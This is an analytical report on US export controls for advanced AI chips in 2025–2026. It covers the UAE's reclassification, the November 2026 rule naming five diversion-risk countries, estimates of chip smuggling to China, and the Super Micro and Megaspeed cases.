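On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into country group A:5, which also contains Japan and South Korea. *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that BIS had also removed the UAE from the groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS first cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for US national security, including a military operation called Epic Fury, and then its commitment to preventing diversion.

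The promotion did less for ordinary Emirati companies than the new group suggests. Members of A:5 normally need no license for advanced AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and made exceptions for recipients on a list. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) gives the names:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
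- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, for 270 days.

The company that finally receives the chips and everyone who will use them must be on the list. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list, but its license applications get a favorable review.

The temporary approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). To stay on the list, the two foreign companies must apply to BIS or become "U.S. companies".

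Other Emirati companies can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. BIS has promised to review each request within 30 days, together with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. They will weigh US interests and the applicant's record and ability to comply. That is faster than most export licensing, but applicants have little guidance. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process "undefined". The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, spelled out the requirements for companies seeking validated status.

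*Moving Up The Country Ladder* describes the UAE as a "trusted node" in the American technology supply chain. More precisely, Washington trusts the Emirati government, eight American companies and, until April 2027, two Emirati ones.

### Five countries move down

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the November 2026 rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), saying it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This is strange because BIS normally writes its own rules and has no obvious reason to credit other agencies. WilmerHale read the sentence as a sign that the government had been divided over whether to issue the rule at all. That seems likely, although the announcement doesn't show which parts BIS disliked.

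The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It restricts how much computing power foreign data centers can provide to Chinese-owned companies and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. The rescission ended a long period of uncertainty. Morrison Foerster notes that nobody had been sure which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied, because some of them restated earlier BIS guidance.

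The rescission removed the country tiers, the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights and the exceptions for close allies and small orders. BIS also abolished validated end user status for data centers, which it had first offered in September 2024. Officials had expected that status to turn foreign data centers into trusted partners. The older, general program for validated end users remains, as does the exception for companies that develop and manufacture chips.

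After the worldwide requirement ended, BIS went back to the country groups it had used since 2023 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by name. It describes the risk of diversion there as "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another. An unacceptable risk would normally justify a ban, but BIS decided to review applications case by case.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the export controls of the company's country are, and how well that country works with BIS on enforcement. A company in Singapore can improve its own security, but it can do little about how well its government works with BIS. For the countries covered since 2023, BIS said that year that it would generally presume approval for buyers without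 a restricted parent. If that policy still applies, an honest company in Kazakhstan, one of those countries, has a better chance of approval than one in Singapore.

Malaysia tried to address US concerns in July 2025, soon after Bloomberg News reported on a draft US rule aimed at Malaysia and Thailand. It began to require a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or transship advanced US-origin AI chips. Malaysia was still put on the list in November 2026, but the permit requirement may help Malaysian buyers now, since BIS says it will consider national export controls when it reviews their applications.

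A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States doesn't need a license to receive chips in any of the five countries. The supplier must report each month's transactions to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, and the model, number and computing power of the chips. Investigators could compare this regular record of deliveries with what they find at the site. But BIS receives the reports after the chips arrive, and the reports don't show whether a chip is still there a year later.

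The commerce secretary can add any other country after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also said it would watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It threatened those countries with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system, and threatened to blacklist their companies. The summary of the rule does not describe any way for a country to gain standing.

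That may revive the doubts about future supply that Microsoft's Brad Smith saw among customers in tier 2 countries. A bank in Chile can buy all the American chips it wants today, but it has no published formula for predicting whether it will still be able to in 2028.

### Is the UAE on the list or not?

Law firms give different accounts of how the November rule affected the UAE. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a new license requirement for the UAE, alongside the one for the five countries. Legal 500 reports that the rule preserved the UAE's favorable treatment from July. The rule's opening summary doesn't mention the UAE.

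The two accounts are compatible, and they probably differ because of how BIS drafted the July rule. In the preamble, BIS said it would keep requiring licenses for the most powerful chips, except for recipients on the list. But as Mondaq noted, BIS changed the binding text only for the less powerful controlled chips. It could leave the text for the most powerful chips unchanged because the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, though unenforced, still formally applied to them.

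In November BIS deleted that requirement. The restored country groups don't cover members of A:5, so exports to the UAE would have needed no license unless BIS wrote a separate provision. Holland & Knight is therefore right to call the provision new, though the policy behind it is not, as Legal 500 says. Listed recipients need no license, and BIS presumes approval for most others, so an unlisted company in Abu Dhabi is better off than a similar company in Singapore.

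### Chip designers, and why Israel is affected

BIS also decides which chip designers to trust. Most designers own no factory, so they send their designs to a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan, and another company may package the chips. A Chinese company can exploit this by ordering advanced processors through a designer that appears to have no connection to it.

In January 2025, two days after the Diffusion Rule came out, BIS published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) to help manufacturers and packagers deal with such orders. They now had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data center chip. A later rule in the Federal Register (2026) explains that they could overcome this presumption if the designer was "approved", meaning that a government committee had reviewed it, or "authorized", meaning that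 it met criteria in the regulations. They could also rely on certain manufacturers or packagers to attest to the finished chip's characteristics.

The November rule narrows these options. A designer must generally be approved or authorized if it or its ultimate parent is in one of the five countries, or in the country groups that raise security, missile or embargo concerns. An attestation about the chip is no longer enough for these designers. BIS also now requires a manufacturer or packager to get a license to ship a chip subject to the strictest control to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized.

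Holland & Knight warns that Israel's large chip design industry will feel the effects immediately. Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5 can count as authorized. Israel is in neither group, so its designers must get approval from BIS or have their manufacturers apply for licenses.

Somewhat oddly, Israel now has good standing as a buyer of advanced AI chips but worse standing as a producer. Under the Diffusion Rule, it complained that Washington didn't trust it as a customer. It belongs to group A:6, whose members need no license to buy these chips, so an Israeli company can now order 50,000 H100s for a data center near Tel Aviv without asking BIS. But if an Israeli startup designs a competing chip and has it made in Taiwan, the manufacturer may need American permission to deliver it.

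BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. That makes sense if Chinese firms use foreign designers as fronts, since such a company could register in Israel as easily as in Singapore. The change also protects American designers from some competition, whether or not anyone intended that.

### The same two buyers under the new rule

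Suppose the Malaysian company from the January 2025 example still wants 30,000 H100s for its data center in Johor. There is no longer a national cap, of which the order would have used 60 percent, but there is also no presumption of approval. The company applies for a license, and BIS weighs the order along with Malaysia's export controls and cooperation.

The company has also lost its alternatives. It can't start with 1,700 chips under the exception for small orders, which BIS has abolished, and it can't earn validated status. BIS may view its application more favorably if the company meets the old security standards, but the rule doesn't guarantee this.

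The American cloud company next door, which owns one million H100s, needs no license, and its supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The Diffusion Rule would have let it move only 70,000 of its chips to Malaysia, and would have required 180 days' notice and FedRAMP High security. The new license requirement for Malaysia would not stop it from moving all one million there next month. Both companies must still check who their customers are, because they need a separate license to provide Chinese-owned companies with more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power.

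So the American company is far better off than it would have been under the Diffusion Rule. The Malaysian company is probably worse off than it would have been under that rule, and certainly worse off than it was in October 2026, when it needed no license.

If the two companies choose Poland instead, neither needs a license. In Abu Dhabi, the American company needs one unless it is among the eight on the list. CoreWeave, a large American cloud provider, is not on the list, so it would need a license in Abu Dhabi but not in Johor.

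### Have the tiers come back?

Legal 500 calls the November rule "'AI Diffusion' 2.0". The name fits the five countries better than the rest of the world, as the table's comparison of local buyers shows. The table excludes Chinese-owned companies and data centers with large Chinese customers, which face restrictions everywhere.

| A local company buying in | Under the Diffusion Rule | Since November 2026 |
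|---|---|---|
| Germany | No license after signing a promise | No license |
| Poland, India | Small orders, capped licenses or validated status | No license |
| Israel | The same as Poland | No license to buy, but limits on chip designers |
| UAE | The same as Poland | License with presumed approval, or none if listed |
| Saudi Arabia | The same as Poland | License, as since 2023 |
| Malaysia, Singapore | The same as Poland | License, case by case |

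Washington is again sorting countries by how much it trusts them, so in that sense the tiers have returned, but the default has changed. Under the Diffusion Rule, a country faced limits unless it was one of 18 partners. Now a country faces limits only if BIS has put it in a suspect group or named it. Legal 500 counts only about 45 countries where chips need a license, so well over a hundred no longer have a rank. The caps, which caused much of the anger at the rule, are also gone.

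The rules now favor a narrower group of companies. The Diffusion Rule offered its best terms for building in tier 2 to companies from the United States and all 18 partners. A Japanese cloud company could have obtained universal status and built in Johor under the same 7 percent limit as Microsoft. Under the November rule, Microsoft needs no license there, while the Japanese company needs one that BIS will consider case by case. Japan has kept its own access to chips, but its companies, many of which do business in Southeast Asia, no longer get the same terms there as American companies.

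The security argument for this is that an American company has executives whom prosecutors can reach and usually has a large domestic business to lose, so it should be more careful about letting chips go missing. But much the same is true of a large Japanese or British company, and a small, newly incorporated Delaware firm may have no more to lose than a reseller in Kuala Lumpur. The Delaware firm still gets the same exemption as Microsoft if its ultimate parent is American. The Diffusion Rule would have made both companies prove that their data centers were secure before granting them universal status, whereas the November rule treats an American headquarters as enough.

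## How many chips have reached China through partner countries?

Several hundred thousand chips had probably reached China through partner countries by the end of 2025, mostly through Southeast Asia, judging by the known cases, but nobody has proved more than a small part of that total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate so far, puts smuggled computing power at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a range from less than half that to more than twice as much. Almost nine-tenths of the computing power in the allegations it collects comes from two unresolved cases, a prosecution over servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro and an investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

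### Counting a hidden trade

The first estimates were small. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China that year. Independent entrepreneurs seemed to be doing most of the smuggling, but CNAS expected larger networks to follow.

Two years later, CNAS published a far higher estimate. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), produced with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips had reached China in 2024, with a 90 percent range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

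They did not count chips. They multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold in a year. Epoch AI, which reused these inputs, gives a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips. With a middle value for each, the calculation is:

$$75\ \text{sellers} \times 1{,}600\ \text{chips} = 120{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

The number of sellers is reasonably well supported, because reporters from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Sales per seller are much harder to estimate. Many sellers had a few dozen chips, while one told the New York Times about a single order for 2,000. A few large sellers could have sold more chips than all the others combined, and reporters may not have met them.

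Epoch AI also made an estimate by adding up cases in which chips reportedly left the legal supply chain. The cases, drawn from indictments and press investigations, totaled nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, a unit in which a chip with twice the H100's 8-bit speed counts as two. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

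The second adjustment matters most. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of the trade, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Suppose that 130,000 H100 equivalents from the known cases really did reach China. The total would then be:

- about 160,000 if investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling;
- 520,000 if they detect 25 percent;
- 1.3 million if they detect 10 percent.

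This simplified version comes close to Epoch AI's result from the case method, which was 530,000 with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate influences the estimate more than any other number, but nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI had hardly any direct evidence for its assumed rate, which it based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The seller method gave Epoch AI a similar estimate of about 700,000, and Epoch combined the two estimates to get 660,000. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both ranges are so wide that they would probably overlap anyway, and the two methods share some press reports as sources. The newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate is not an independent check either, because its analyst projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward.

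| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, known cases only | to end of 2025 | nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents | none given |
| Epoch AI, full model | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The share of China's computing power that comes from smuggled chips also depends on what counts as Chinese computing power. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips would be about a third of the national total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a larger total, about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, partly because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's own figure for smuggling would be only about 16 percent of that total.

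BIS had approved 879,000 chips for China by May 2026, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. But smugglers also brought in Blackwell chips, which no license allowed. Their customers seem to have been scattered. Companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time from one dealer, far too few on their own for frontier training.

### Customs records and the market in China

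Customs records offer evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on guessing how much goes unnoticed. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap well. Selling the restricted chips is legal in China, so importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, but exporters in Malaysia have good reason to declare them as something else.

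The missing $3.2 billion in servers would represent about 180,000 H100 equivalents at the prices Epoch AI used for the Super Micro case. That assumes all the servers contained advanced AI chips, which is unlikely. Customs offices also differ in how they record goods that pass through a third country, so Epoch AI claims only that the data are consistent with smuggling.

Imports into Malaysia are even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan shipped almost $1.9 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. Malaysia was building data centers rapidly, and companies were hurrying to buy before the Diffusion Rule took effect. Some of the servers may have gone on to China, but an investigator can't tell how many from the export figures.

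In July 2025 the Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had entered China in three months, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100 equivalents. Its reporters relied on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of any diversion.

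The smallest figure comes from C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes, many with ties to the defense industry, bought at least 56 restricted chips. These figures are best read as a minimum because C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, which leaves out any that a smuggler declared as "computer parts".

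All these estimates stop at about the end of 2025, and prices are the best hint of what happened next. In mid-2025, dealers in China charged roughly 50 percent more than American sellers for racks with Nvidia's B200 chips. By November 2026, according to unverified listings, they were asking more than five times the American price for B300 servers. If those listings are even roughly right, banned chips had become much scarcer relative to demand. Epoch AI thought the disruption of several large smuggling operations might have reduced the flow of chips, though growing demand would also push up prices.

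### The usual route

In most of the larger cases, a company outside the restricted countries orders servers and tells the supplier it will use them itself. After the servers reach a partner country, someone repackages them and sends them on to customers that brokers have found in China.

The company also needs something to show an inspector. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told a House committee in 2025 that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already sent to China and attached them to other machines before an inspection, a method uncovered by the news site The Information. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* concludes that evasion is probably more common than analysts suspected, partly because they had underestimated how well such tricks work together.

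Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand appear repeatedly, and all three are among the five countries that BIS named as diversion risks in November 2026. India is not among the five and its buyers need no license, although one of the routes that C4ADS traced included India.

The reported routes also include closer allies. Sources told the Financial Times that Nvidia products had begun to reach China through European countries that the restrictions did not cover, according to Finansavisen's *Smugles for milliarder* (2025), a Norwegian account of the investigation. They did not say which countries or how many chips were involved. The route in the Super Micro case passed through Taiwan, which was in tier 1.

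Some smugglers didn't need a partner country. Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman in Texas, admitted using his company, Hao Global, in a scheme to smuggle H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million to China, according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* (2025). US authorities arrested two more people in the same operation. Prosecutors say the group had the chips sent to an American warehouse, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and tried to export the chips.

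Hsu's admission makes this one of the best-established cases, but it accounts for less than 1 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's table of cases. Epoch AI relies on his plea deal and counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China.

Other governments may not treat a breach of American export rules as a crime. In February 2025, according to Pacific Forum, Singapore arrested three men over servers containing Nvidia chips that had gone on to Malaysia. Prosecutors charged them with fraud by false representation. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs explains in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but acts when companies break its own laws. Openly shipping a server to China may therefore not be a crime in Singapore, even though lying to the supplier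 may be.

### The Super Micro case

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment they had filed two days earlier, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). They charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant, as it said the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

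The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for the company's own use. Prosecutors say Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave false documents to Super Micro's compliance staff to get the orders approved.

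Company-1 paid $2.5 billion for the servers it bought at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. Press reports often give this figure as the value of the smuggled servers. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but they put a value only on those that went between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

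Even the lower figure is large. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. With the same mix of chips, $510 million would buy:

$$141{,}000 \times \frac{510}{2{,}500} \approx 29{,}000\ \text{H100 equivalents}$$

That is nearly as many as the Malaysian company in the earlier example wanted for its whole data center. Prosecutors say this quantity left for China within a few weeks, but they do not say it all went to one buyer.

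The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, nonworking copies of Super Micro's products, to hide the missing machines. Super Micro's auditors inspected Company-1's stock in August 2025, after the real servers had gone. Prosecutors say the defendants later used some of the same dummies to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker at the warehouse using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies.

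Each defendant faces three conspiracy charges, the most serious of which carries up to 20 years in prison. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang was still a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the case. All three men are presumed innocent unless convicted. If prosecutors prove their account, a top executive at an American manufacturer would have helped run the largest known diversion scheme.

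### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. No one has charged the company with smuggling, and much of the public information comes from press investigations that relied on trade data, internal documents or unnamed officials.

Megaspeed grew unusually fast. Singapore company records show its assets rising from $32.9 million in 2023 to $2.98 billion in 2024, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*. Its liabilities rose to almost the same amount, so it had very little capital of its own. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarizes a New York Times investigation that traced Megaspeed to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, which had set up a unit in Singapore in 2023. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had Chinese ties. C4ADS later found that Megaspeed had a complicated ownership structure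 and that its ultimate owners may have links to China.

The main suspicion rests on a subtraction. Bloomberg News reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000:

$$136{,}000 - 86{,}000 = 50{,}000$$

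These 50,000 processors, mostly Blackwell chips, account for about 111,000 of the H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's table. But a processor missing from Nvidia's list might have been in storage, at a site Nvidia had not visited, or with another lawful buyer, rather than in China. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the 50,000 had reached China.

According to the Observer, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg in October 2026 that Nvidia had counted every processor deployed at Megaspeed. That may well be true, but it would not resolve the discrepancy, because a count of deployed processors leaves out any still in their boxes or on their way to another country.

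Megaspeed's internal records show a lot of business with Chinese customers, but Reuters found nothing in them showing that hardware had reached China. The records also did not identify the final users. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries the Reuters story, which reviewed 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 worth $13.3 billion. A fuller version, Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, describes a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems involving Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. That order was part of an agreement to supply computing power from data centers outside China, which would explain why a Chinese group was paying for chips in Southeast Asia.

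The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes how Bloomberg News found Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data center with links to Megaspeed. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had used a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan, and the bank's filing included the serial number. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which identified the rack as made by Gigabyte in Taiwan. Another company at the site, whose parent is based in Tokyo, had listed a GB200 server in its own loan documents.

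The rack in Shanghai is good evidence that somebody got banned machines into China. It holds 72 chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Huang had claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle, and David Sacks had made much the same argument for worrying less about diversion. The evidence linking the rack to Megaspeed is weaker. Shuoyao provides services to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg could not establish how the rack had reached China or whether Megaspeed had diverted it (Thomas 2026, *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle*).

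US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, quoted in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not claim any diversion had taken place. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing.

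Singapore's police and customs service had begun their own investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025, over possible false declarations about server purchases. For about four months, they did not know that the United States was investigating the company too. They found out on June 24, when BIS officials came to check Megaspeed's equipment. Singapore has since complained that the United States gave it little help in getting information from Super Micro, another supplier in the investigation.

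The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police are investigating whether they then went somewhere else. The police also investigated Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, who is not related to Jensen Huang. In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offense connected with the declarations, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role at the company and barred her from returning to Singapore. Their inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people was still open in November 2026. That month Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his connection with Alice Huang, and the board reinstated him 11 days later.

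Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has followed American export rules and cooperated with BIS's inspections. It also says Alice Huang left in August 2025. The company has hired an American law firm to review its processors and its compliance with the rules. If the law firm can match serial numbers to all 136,000 processors, it could show whether the 50,000 were ever missing.

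## Would the tiers have stopped the smuggling?

The Diffusion Rule would have made the largest known smuggling schemes hard to repeat, but smaller dealers could probably have continued by telling a few more lies. The rule came too late to affect much of the trade in the two biggest cases. Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, and at least $510 million of the servers in the Super Micro case allegedly left for China between late April and mid-May. The defendants may have been rushing to beat the deadline, or the timing may be a coincidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would also have let orders already in transit on May 15 arrive under the old terms until June 16. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. A fairer test is whether anyone could have run the same schemes under the tiers.

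### The country cap

Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro indictment, paid for servers equivalent to about 141,000 H100s in 2024 and 2025. The basic cap would have limited all the unvalidated buyers in a tier 2 country to a combined 50,000 over three years. If Company-1 had won every license under that cap, other local buyers could have placed only small orders. BIS planned to publish running totals, so those buyers would have had good reason to ask who had used up the cap.

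Critics are right that a cap doesn't separate honest orders from dishonest ones. BIS would have presumed approval until a country reached its limit, which would have helped a front company with a convincing purchase order. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* asks how officials would have chosen between applicants competing for the last of a country's allocation, and predicts that companies would have applied before their deals were final. This would have favored early applicants, and a smuggler with forged contracts can apply very quickly.

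Smugglers could also have spread their orders across the tier 2 countries, which numbered well over a hundred and had caps totaling more than five million H100s. But they would have needed a front company, a warehouse and a way of getting the chips out in each new country. Large orders also attract attention in places where few people build data centers, so an order for 20,000 H100s that looks normal in Johor would be hard to explain in Bolivia.

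### Small orders

The exception for small orders looks like the rule's weakest point. It would have let a buyer import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. In the calculation behind the best-known estimate of smuggling in 2024, a typical dealer in China sold about 1,600 chips a year, so one front company could have kept one dealer in business. Seventy-five front companies could have imported:

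$$75 \times 1{,}700 = 127{,}500\ \text{H100s}$$

That is slightly more than the 120,000 chips that 75 such dealers would have sold.

The conditions in BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* would have been easy to get around. The text sets no limit on the number of shipments, so a buyer could have avoided giving BIS advance notice by splitting its yearly allowance into nine shipments. Buyers themselves were supposed to tell BIS when they had used up their allowance. CSIS points out that a buyer with none left could have ordered through another company that still had some, and that exporters generally can't see whether a customer passes chips on.

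Still, BIS would have had a signed certificate for every order. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, also required them to enter a special code in their electronic export filings, so an analyst could have found every small order leaving the United States. That would have helped investigators notice several buyers with the same signatory or address. But the filings cover only goods leaving the United States, so for a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, BIS would have had only the certificate.

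CSIS concluded that the two rules of January 2025 closed most of the earlier loopholes, and that small orders and capped licenses would have let through "much smaller quantities". This seems right for any single buyer, but whether it holds for the trade as a whole depends on how quickly BIS could have spotted front companies, which are cheap to set up.

### Trusted status

Smugglers are unlikely to agree to audits voluntarily, but the Diffusion Rule would have required a company that wanted more chips than the cap allowed to let its records be audited.

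Megaspeed is an example of what BIS might have found. Its reported imports were far larger than a tier 2 country's whole cap. Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba's subsidiary Apex lent the company money in 2024 through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Given the rules on foreign influence, a company with that loan seems unlikely to have qualified for validated status.

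The approval process would also have favored caution. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a committee of departments must agree unanimously to grant validated status but can revoke it by majority vote. One doubtful department could therefore have kept Megaspeed out.

Trusted status would have been less effective against a company that qualified honestly and cheated later. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* let an applicant offer a "credible plan" for meeting the security standards instead of a record of meeting them, so a new company could have qualified. After that, BIS would have relied on reports and inspections, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly used dummy servers to prepare for an inspection.

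### Free access for close allies

BIS might not have seen a tier 1 buyer's signed promise until the buyer had about 16,000 H100s, more than nine times the yearly limit for small orders elsewhere. A dealer who found it too difficult to operate in Malaysia could have registered a company in a tier 1 country such as the Netherlands.

Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that BIS intended its exceptions for destinations, buyers and quantities with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse. The argument is reasonable on average, since the 18 partners mostly have capable customs services and their own export controls. But smugglers choose their route after seeing the rules, so a country's past record is a poor guide to how much smuggling it will see once it becomes the easiest place to buy chips.

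The Taiwanese leg of the Super Micro case is weaker evidence against tier 1 than it seems. The servers allegedly went from the United States to the company's own facilities in Taiwan, which the tiers would have allowed freely, but delivering them from there to a buyer in Southeast Asia would have needed a license or another exception. In the Texas case, the smugglers collected the chips at an American warehouse, and a ranking of foreign countries doesn't cover domestic sales.

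### What a license requirement adds

The best argument for the tiers is their worldwide license requirement. It lets BIS turn down a large order before the chips leave, and it makes selling without a license an offense even if nobody can prove where the chips went. Without it, investigators have to find out about a sale and then show that somebody lied about it or sent the chips on.

If Megaspeed had needed licenses from the start, BIS would also have had its orders on file when the investigation began.

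Countries that have needed licenses since October 2023 can be roughly compared with those that haven't. Vietnam has needed them, and investigators at C4ADS still traced restricted chips through it to China, so requiring licenses doesn't fully stop smuggling through a country. But the largest alleged schemes ran through Malaysia and Singapore, where most buyers needed no license. Smugglers may have chosen those countries to avoid the paperwork or because their big data center markets had the servers, and this comparison isn't enough to tell which.

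### Who would have checked?

All of this assumes BIS has enough people to read the files and visit the buildings. Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, which has to cover every controlled product from machine tools to missile parts. That budget is less than half the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* counts 25 export control officers abroad, who do much of the checking that foreign buyers use American goods as they promised. Exporting chips to about 45 countries now requires a license, so many of those countries can't have their own officer.

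The administration wants to make BIS much larger. For 2027 it asked Congress for $450 million, which would pay for 290 more special agents, 57 analysts and more than 65 officers abroad. BIS would also hire 38 engineers to serve as expert witnesses in criminal trials. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle.

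Kessler also pointed to penalties, which rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But fines on large companies are weak evidence about smuggling. One of the biggest recent settlements, $252 million from Applied Materials, was over chipmaking equipment, not chips, and a front company in Johor has no assets left to seize by the time it is fined.

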